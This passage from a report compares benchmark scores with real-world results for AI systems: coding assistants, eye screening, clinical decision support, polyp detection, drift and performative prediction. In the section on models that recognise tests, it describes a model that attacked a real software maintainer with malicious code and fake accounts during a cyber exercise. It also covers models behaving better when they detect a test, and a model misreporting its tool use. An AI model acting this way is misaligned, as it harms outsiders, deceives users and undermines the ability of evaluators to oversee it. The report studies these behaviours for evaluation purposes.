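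After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This mistake may help explain the slowdown. They were free to ignore the tools, so developers who wanted to finish quickly and knew when AI would help should have been no slower on average with AI allowed. Some may also have accepted a slower method because it took less effort.

Human review worked in that the code the developers finally merged rarely contained mistakes. Their projects had strict standards, they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time. Screen recordings also showed that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. A benchmark that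 marks finished code as right or wrong doesn't measure how developers spend that time.

How much AI helps developers depends heavily on the setting. Becker and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which AI made developers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. An outsider starting such a small program can benefit from information the model supplies. The developers in METR's trial had more knowledge of their own projects than the model could supply, including many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems.

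METR (2026) ran a follow-up that began in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, although both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the saving. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

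A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back even a small share of their work where AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit but 50% on the tasks they hold back, which make up a fifth of their work. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, while the true saving would be about 13%.

Other methods avoid this problem but have others. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. But people had chosen to give these tasks to an AI agent, and nobody did them by hand for comparison. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed, and there is no equally good estimate to replace it. The difference between the developers'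 beliefs and their measured times is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

### Whose outcome, and when?

METR counted the time of the developers who did the tasks, but not the time of the colleagues who reviewed their code. A tool could save one person's time by creating work for another. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should name everyone affected and measure utility for each of them separately:

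utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here is a list of measurements, such as the quality of decisions or how much a student remembers later. If "before" means what the person could do at the same time without help, the formula measures assistance, as METR's trial did. If it means what they could do before ever using the system, and the later test is also unassisted, the formula measures learning or loss of skill. A student might get better marks with a chatbot and still do worse in an exam without one.

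Mondal and Bhardwaj base their argument on 28 cases, in which they find three recurring faults: evaluators use a convenient measure in place of the real goal, mistake short-term performance for lasting ability, or report averages that hide failures in particular groups. These faults occur in several fields, but the cases can't establish how common they are because there is no comparison group of systems that worked as their benchmarks had suggested. Some cases involve older predictive models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, although the paper is about generative AI.

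### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Workflow can also prevent a system from giving any answer. In 2018, Google began testing a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in Thai clinics, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists. Patients could wait weeks for a result, which the system was meant to deliver within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics.

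Google had set the system to reject unclear images to avoid wrong diagnoses. It rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Patients' pupils need to be wide for a clear photograph, but most clinics had no room they could darken properly. Patients whose images failed were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see that a rejected image showed no disease. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

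Suppose a system detects 90% of cases in the images it accepts but rejects the images of 21% of patients. The system would score 90% on a benchmark of clear images but detect only 71% of all cases at the first visit. How many cases clinics find among the rejected patients depends on how many of those patients make a second trip.

The system seems to have remained accurate. In a later study at nine Thai sites, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that it was 94.7% accurate at identifying disease that threatened sight, about the same as retina specialists. More training on clear photographs would have helped the clinics little. They needed darker rooms, better connections and a rule that let nurses or specialists deal with rejected images.

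### A study of 300,000 calls

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* by Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025) did not involve patients seeking care, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the more than 300,000 medical interactions it cites from the study as "real". If they were, they would be some of the best field evidence available.

Hippocratic AI hired 6,234 American nurses and doctors to test its telephone agent, which gives patients information, follows up on their care and handles administrative work, but does not diagnose. The company's chief executive describes their 307,038 conversations with it as "test calls" and counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper about the agent, also places the study before deployment.

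The clinicians flagged possible errors, which other nurses and then doctors reviewed. Over four versions of the agent, the share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. Errors that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. Errors that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%, so a version with fewer errors overall could still have more severe-harm errors.

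These results suggest that large-scale testing by people can find faults for developers to fix, though the company was testing its own product. They don't show a gap between benchmarks and deployment, because they include neither a benchmark score nor the outcomes of real patients. The testers were also unusually good users, since a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and the people in the Oxford trial often did not. Even 100,000 calls without a severe error would be compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000, which would mean about 55 severe errors in 1.85 million patient calls.

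### When people and systems catch each other's errors

An imperfect system can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the person using it. AI Consult, a tool for primary care, checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem, but the clinician decides whether to change anything. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) summarises a trial covering 39,849 visits, in which clinicians with access to AI made 32% fewer history-taking errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The trial detected no harm caused by the AI's advice.

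*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) includes 12 safety reports, which describe both failures by the software and failures to use its advice. In the group without AI, the software ran without clinicians seeing its output, and in three incidents it raised alerts that might have prevented the error if the clinician had seen them. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, died. In the group with AI, another patient died although the software had repeatedly recommended checking the patient's breathing and giving oxygen. In three other incidents in that group, the software failed to suggest a safer alternative. There were too few reports to compare the groups.

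The benefit to patients is less certain than the fall in errors. Differences in how patients said they felt soon afterwards were small and not statistically significant. The step from fewer errors to better health is still what Raman and colleagues call an outcome assumption.

Human review becomes harder to justify as a system improves. In the formula above, a reviewer raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − k)

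A reviewer improves a system's accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they overturn right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time and the reviewer overturns 2% of its right answers, they need to correct more than 18% of its wrong ones. If the system is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers its accuracy even if they correct every mistake. Review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are much more harmful than those it introduces.

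An organisation can measure k and c before relying on its reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too heavily on an AI system. A hospital could mix cases with known right and wrong AI answers into its radiologists' ordinary work and count how many of each they accept. It would need to repeat the exercise, because staff may grow tired of alerts or come to trust them too much.

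## Polyp detection in trials and in routine colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Several AI tools now analyse the video during the examination and mark possible polyps. Researchers have tested these tools in both controlled trials and ordinary clinics, so colonoscopy is a good case for comparing efficacy with effectiveness.

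### The tool and the detection rate

The first such tool approved in the United States was GI Genius, sold by Medtronic. A neural network processes the video and draws a green box around any suspected polyp on the doctor's screen. According to *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020), the developers trained and tested GI Genius on videos of 2,684 polyps. It detected 99.7% of polyps and drew false boxes in 0.9% of frames. A colonoscopy has about 50,000 frames, so at that rate false boxes would appear for 15 to 18 seconds in total.

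The 99.7% is in effect a benchmark score. It comes from videos of polyps that doctors had already found, so it doesn't show how many more polyps they would find with the tool. Doctors miss a polyp either because they don't recognise it on the screen or because they never bring it into view, and the tool can only help with the first problem.

Clinical studies mostly report the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous polyp). Pathologists confirm each adenoma under a microscope. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and European medical societies expect a rate of at least 25%. In one study of 136 specialists, rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%.

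An examination that finds one adenoma and misses three others counts the same toward the adenoma detection rate as one that finds all four, so researchers often count adenomas per examination as well. The rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas, so comparisons between groups of similar patients are more informative than the rates alone.

### Controlled trials

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) combined 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients. The detection rate was 44.7% with an AI tool and 36.7% without one. The size of the gain varied across trials, but 40 of the 44 favoured the tool. Doctors knew when they were using the tool, which the reviewers warn may have affected the results.

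Repici and colleagues ran one of the first of these trials. Six doctors at three Italian centres examined 685 patients in the autumn of 2019. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies, and the protocol required at least six minutes of inspection. The doctors used GI Genius on a randomly selected group of the patients. They knew which patients were in this group, but the pathologists did not.

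The detection rate was 54.8% with the tool and 40.4% without it. About 12 points of the 14.4-point difference came from patients whose largest adenoma was smaller than 10 mm. Repici and colleagues thought it unlikely that the doctors had made less effort without the tool, because the rate without it was higher than the 35% previously recorded at one of the centres, and inspections took about as long in both groups. Neither fact rules out extra effort with the tool. Medtronic lent the equipment, and two of the researchers had received consultancy fees from the company.

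### Routine practice

Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues installed GI Genius in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022 (*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, 2023). Doctors received the standard training but were not told what the researchers expected to find. They decided for themselves when to turn the tool on, and did so in 97% of eligible examinations.

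The researchers compared 619 examinations by 24 doctors after the tool arrived with 619 by the same doctors before. They also tracked five Stanford units without the tool, in case detection was changing for other reasons. In the unit with the tool, the detection rate fell from 41.8% to 40.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, combined 12 non-randomised studies, including the one at Stanford. When all patients are added together, the detection rate was 36.3% with AI and 35.8% without. This half-point difference understates the combined result because more than a third of the patients came from one Israeli hospital, where the rate was 30.3% with the tool and 35.2% before it.

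When Wei and colleagues instead averaged the ratios from the separate studies, the detection rate was 1.13 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.01 to 1.28). From a starting rate of 35.8%, that would be a gain of about 4.7 points. The evidence for this ratio is weak because ten of the 12 studies used only earlier patients as the comparison group, and the result was not statistically significant without two studies published only as abstracts.

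Randomised trials in everyday settings avoid the problem of comparing different periods. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at five German practices, with 914 patients analysed. The ten doctors had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies. They used EndoMind, which the research team had built and which had performed about as well as commercial tools on a shared benchmark. The detection rate was 34.5% with EndoMind and 32.9% without it.

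*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) tested another commercial tool at seven university and non-university hospitals in Europe and Canada. Among 497 patients, the detection rate was 38.4% with the tool and 37.7% without it. *No Effect of Computer-Aided Diagnosis on Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection* (Zimmermann-Fraedrich, Sehner and colleagues, 2025) also reports a negative result from a large pragmatic trial at several centres.

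### Studies that found a benefit

Other studies in ordinary settings did find a benefit. Seager, Sharp and colleagues describe COLO-DETECT, a pragmatic randomised trial in routine British practice, in *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*. MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy's 'Intelligent' Module Ups Polyp Detection* reports that the trial recruited 2,032 patients at 12 National Health Service hospitals in England. The detection rate was 56.6% with GI Genius and 48.4% without. Medtronic funded the trial. The doctors knew when they were using the tool, but the pathologists and statisticians did not.

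Doctors at a community centre in the United States randomised 1,100 patients and had a detection rate of 42.5% with AI and 34.4% without. The gain was 13.5 points in the first half of the trial and 3.8 in the second. Enthusiasm for the new tool may have worn off, but chance could also explain the drop. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 21 points if the two halves had equal numbers of patients.

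The largest study covers the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received GI Genius, a computer-aided detection device, with 97 that had not yet received it, using about 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after the devices arrived. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points.

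This is the effect of making the tool available, whether or not doctors turned it on. The researchers had no record of its use in individual examinations. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 of the doctors, in which about three-quarters said they used the tool in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations.

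### How much the studies disagree

The results of these studies are more compatible than they appear, even though only some found a significant gain. The table shows the estimated gain from each study, with the Stanford and VA figures converted from published odds ratios.

| Study | Gain in detection rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ladabaum and colleagues (Stanford) | 3.2 | −4.5 to 11.0 |
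| Lux and colleagues (German practices) | 1.6 | −4.5 to 7.7 |
| Maas and colleagues (seven hospitals) | 0.7 | −7.8 to 9.3 |
| Seager and colleagues (COLO-DETECT) | 8.3 | 3.9 to 12.7 |
| American community centre | 8.1 | 2.4 to 13.8 |
| Dominitz and colleagues (VA) | 4.9 | 3.5 to 6.1 |

Although the detection rate at Stanford fell, the Stanford estimate is positive because it adjusts for changes at the other units and differences between patients. The paper's title says that the tool "does not improve" performance, but the data are compatible with a gain as large as the 8 points in the controlled trials.

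A true gain of 5 points would fit all six intervals. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 patients in each group. Lux and colleagues had about 460 per group, which gave them roughly a 35% chance of a statistically significant result if the true gain was 5 points. Maas and colleagues had about 250 per group, which gave them about a 20% chance. Both teams had chosen their sample sizes to detect a gain of 9 points, based on early trials.

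Controlled trials still seem to have overstated the benefit somewhat. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a review of 48 trials, estimates each device's effect separately. It estimates that GI Genius multiplies the detection rate by 1.15. For VA facilities that started at 50.7%, that implies a gain of 7.6 percentage points, but the actual gain was about two-thirds of that.

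### Explanations for the gap

Selective publication may explain part of the difference, as it did for nudges. Lux and colleagues note that Soleymanjahi's team rated the certainty of the trial evidence as very low, partly because of publication bias.

Confounding is a good explanation for the results of the weakest studies. The Israeli hospital compared different periods, so its fall of 4.9 points could reflect a change in patients or staff. Confounding can't explain the small gains in the German and international trials, because they assigned patients at random.

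Doctors who know that a trial is testing a new tool may inspect the bowel more carefully when they use it. Blinded studies give conflicting evidence on this. A Chinese double-blind trial listed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* still found a gain of 6 percentage points (34% against 28%). Spadaccini and colleagues describe another study in which a second observer could see the tool's output but the doctors could not, and the tool added only 1.1 percentage points. Lack of blinding can't by itself explain why COLO-DETECT succeeded and the German trial didn't, because the doctors in both knew when they were using AI.

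High baseline skill is a less convincing explanation. Lux and Maas both suggest it as a reason for their results, since doctors who already find most adenomas have less room to improve. But Dominitz and colleagues studied 269 doctors at facilities with the tool and found no link between a doctor's earlier detection rate and the size of the gain. In COLO-DETECT, the gain was also large even though the starting rate was high.

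Doctors may also dismiss correct alerts or inspect the bowel less thoroughly because they trust the tool. The share of adenomas they find is roughly

share found = e × r

where e is the share that the camera brings into view and r is the share of those that the doctor recognises. Suppose a doctor brings 85% into view and recognises 87% of them, and so finds 74%. If the tool raises recognition to 97%, the doctor will find 82%. But if the doctor also becomes less thorough and brings only 76% into view, the share found falls back to 74%.

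Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues surveyed the Stanford doctors to help explain the trial's negative result (*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, 2024). Of the 22 who replied, 86% had been enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy before the trial, so hostility to the tool is an unlikely explanation. Afterwards, 43% found the false boxes bothersome, and only two doctors thought the tool had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. Almost half thought it had made them focus more on bringing the whole bowel lining into view.

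These are opinions, and the study did not measure e or r. Inspection times changed little in most of the studies, but a doctor can spend the same time and still see less of the bowel. Reviewers could use the recordings that Lux and colleagues made, which include the tool's predictions, to count the correct boxes that doctors dismissed and estimate how much of the bowel was visible.

Long-term use of AI could make doctors worse at detecting polyps without it. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a Polish study in which the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.1% after clinics introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. If doctors do lose skill, a trial that compares their work with and without AI will overstate its benefit, because their unaided work will be worse than it was before they began using it.

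### From adenomas to cancers

The detection rate is a proxy for how many cancers colonoscopy prevents. Spadaccini and colleagues report that each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate is associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer among that doctor's patients. If the same relationship held for increases due to AI, the VA's gain of 4.9 points would mean about 14% fewer cancers.

That forecast assumes that the extra adenomas found with AI matter as much as those a more careful doctor finds. Many of them are tiny and unlikely to become cancer. In the 44 trials, the number of advanced growths per examination was almost the same with AI (0.16) as without (0.15), although the share of patients with at least one rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors using AI also removed almost two more harmless polyps per ten examinations. The VA study had no data on polyp size, so it can't show whether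 its extra adenomas were dangerous.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of cancer diagnoses in American health records. Among patients examined in 2022–2025, 0.11% had a cancer diagnosis 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.21% of those examined in 2015–2019. But the researchers compared the two periods without separating examinations that used AI from those that didn't. Patients examined after the middle of 2023 also had less than 36 months of follow-up by the time of the report, which would lower the 2022–2025 figure unless the researchers corrected for it. The lead researcher, Muhammad Ali Butt, calls the result an association in time and does not attribute all of it to AI.

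Medical bodies have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. According to Lux and colleagues, a guideline in the *British Medical Journal* advises against using the tools, while the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends them. The VA has bought them for all its facilities.

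## How testing and deployment change what is measured

A system, its inputs and the people around it can all change after a test. For example, doctors who rely on a polyp detector may get worse at finding polyps themselves. Some changes have unrelated causes, while others happen because people act on the system's output or try to make the system fail. Some language models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

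### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs, tools or model after it has been tested. For example, a hospital buys new scanners, a website changes its layout, or a developer updates a model. Suppose a tumour classifier is 92% accurate when a hospital installs it and loses half a percentage point each month. After a year it will be 86% accurate, even though the original test was done correctly.

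How often a general-purpose product misbehaves can change during a single model's deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how often ChatGPT misbehaved in 20 ways, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The median variation in these rates during a single model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, but among the largest changes, those between models were greater.

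These figures show variation rather than steady decay, and users' behaviour is only one possible cause. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each conversation) and made other adjustments. These changes make the variation harder for researchers to explain, but they matter less to customers, who get the system prompt as part of the product. Some of the variation is probably due to chance, because the rarest kinds of misbehaviour have small weekly counts.

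The definition of a failure can also change over time. California required companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated driving system hands over control or a person takes it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the state has since expanded its safety reporting beyond disengagements. Anyone comparing records from before and after the new rules would have to separate changes in the cars from changes in what companies report.

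### Feedback

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alert is correct and staff treat the patient in time to prevent sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. The table shows how this affects the score of a hypothetical alarm for kidney injury. The alarm flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 60 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would develop an injury. Giving the flagged patients extra care prevents half of their injuries.

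| | Silent mode | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop an injury | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged patients who develop one | 60 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Share of injuries flagged | 60% | 43% |

The alarm prevents 30 injuries, yet both measures of its accuracy get worse. Feedback can also make a system look better than it is. If an alert leads doctors to order more tests, they may find mild cases they would otherwise have missed, and the alerts for those patients then count as correct.

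Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). An ordinary test measures a model's error on a fixed set of data. They define a model's performative risk as its error on the data that appear once people are using it:

performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data from D(θ)

D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. If a different model would lead people to act differently, the data would differ too. Two models' scores on the same existing dataset therefore may not show which would do better in use.

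Retraining on recent data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of kidney injury without extra care, and each percentage point of forecast risk prompts enough care to lower the actual risk by *s* points. If the developer keeps retraining the model on the latest outcomes, then

next forecast = 40% − s × current forecast

With s = 0.5, the forecasts run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, and settle at about 26.7%. With s = 1, they alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Patients receive plenty of care after a high forecast, so the next model predicts that they are safe, and they then receive none. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

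Even a settled forecast can mislead. In the first case, the model is perfectly calibrated because it predicts a 26.7% risk of injury and 26.7% of patients develop one. But a doctor who withheld extra care because of that forecast would expose these patients to a 40% risk.

Chatbots create feedback too, because their answers influence what users type next. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and GPT-5.2, removed the older model's last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. After GPT-5.4's release, they did the same with conversations from its own deployment. The model and the test software were the same both times, so any difference in misbehaviour beyond chance had to come from the conversations. The largest difference in any of the 20 categories of misbehaviour was about 2.5-fold. That difference combines feedback with ordinary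 drift, because the conversations also came from different months.

### People who want a safeguard to fail

Some users study a system's safeguards, try to get around them, and repeat and share whatever works. Many people do this to fraud filters and chatbots' safety training, but few do it to tumour classifiers. A benchmark of fixed attacks can't include what people will try after seeing the safeguard.

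If a model counts as robust on an item only when it withstands every attack tried, then adding attacks can lower its score but never raise it:

robustness to all possible attacks ≤ robustness to the attacks tested

A fixed set of attacks gives at best an upper bound on robustness. The 3/n rule for rare failures doesn't help, because it assumes test cases resemble the cases that will occur in use. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 random attempts may succeed thousands of times a day after somebody publishes it.

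*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 image models with built-in defences, using a stronger standard set of attacks. They found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points, and the models' true accuracy under attack could be lower still. In another study that Talluri cites, researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When they judged each model by the attack that harmed it most, accuracy fell below random guessing, so an average across attacks would have been badly misleading.

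Talluri found no field studies of attacks on deployed systems among the nine sources reviewed. The laboratory results show that developers often overestimate robustness, but they do not show how much protection a safeguard loses after a month of use.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to test their safety before release. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, led to one of the most detailed studies of this problem.

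In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had enabled internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

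In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 fully simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
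| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Attacks occurred in at most 1% of runs with the Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5. These models also wrote in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend.

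The newer models may have scored low because Anthropic made them safer, or because they recognised the test and behaved well. Suppose one model attacks in 1% of runs whether or not it recognises a test. A second model recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Both score 1%, but the second will attack ten times as often in real use if neither has reason to suspect a test.

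When they held back, the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This difference is some evidence of better training, but a model that was trying to pass a test might also give the newer models' reasons. Studying only the runs in which a model's reasoning didn't mention a test wouldn't be enough either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though the question may have suggested that answer.

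Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

The institute's researchers also replayed the original incident from just before the attack, with simulated tools. They edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. A benchmark of questions about right and wrong would not have revealed this fault. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some of them it depended on how the researchers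 worded the question. One of the five was Opus 5, which had attacked in only 1% of the new exercises. That figure isn't directly comparable with its replay result, because the replay began with an attack under way and counted further preparation as continuing it.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, if it attacks because it has concluded that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, because models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 had described the real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its staff's use of a model.

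### Tests built from real conversations

A test is harder for a model to recognise when it is built from real use. Before releasing a model, as with GPT-5.4, OpenAI has it write new replies in past conversations. Automated graders count each kind of misbehaviour in those replies, and OpenAI uses the rates to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders examine real conversations so that the company can check the forecasts.

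GPT-5.2 could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. If a model behaves well in replays, it is therefore less likely to be doing so because it recognized a test.

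Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also found that when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. An older test, made of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, was right in 54% of the same cases, which is close to chance. Over a wider set of categories, the replays were right 84% of the time.

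For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted rates of misbehavior no more accurately overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product. OpenAI has since fixed the difference they suspect was the main cause. Their accuracy figures also depend on the graders. If a grader misses the same fault before and after release, the forecast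 will look accurate even though both counts are too low.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, where chance is 50%.

A replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Agents are also difficult to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore used a second model to imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by its staff. Given the original files and records of past tool use, the second model imitated the tools so well that another model, asked to pick the real session from a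 pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it does not show that its forecasts are accurate. UK AISI has built a similar simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

Old conversations may also contain nothing like the work a new model can do. OpenAI built one internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI reports that staff using the model under supervision saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing deployment evaluations had not captured.

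## Studies that compare benchmark scores with field results

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it had both the test results and conversations from after the release. A hospital buying a tumour classifier usually has only a benchmark score. It can still learn a good deal about how well the classifier will work in practice without running a randomised trial.

### Six designs without randomisation

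The table lists six designs, roughly from cheapest to most informative.

| Design | What the evaluator does | Causes of the gap it can detect | Causes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out whole sites | Trains on some hospitals and tests on others | Reliance on particular scanners, patients or habits | Shortcuts that work at every site, later changes, users |
| Holding out later periods | Trains on older cases and tests on newer ones | Drift up to the date of the test | Drift after it, new sites, users |
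| Sampling items from real use | Picks test items at random from real requests or cases | A wrong mix of inputs, and kinds of input the benchmark lacks | What people do with the answers |
| Silent mode | Runs the system on live cases and hides its output | Late or missing data, faults in local software, false alerts | Whether staff act on alerts, and feedback |
| Local validation before launch | Compares the exact version with confirmed local outcomes and sets the threshold | A poor threshold, or a different definition of the outcome | Rare failures, and behaviour under a real workload |
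| Monitoring with outcome checks | Follows up a sample of cases after launch | Drift, and failures that arise from how staff use the system | What would have happened without the system |

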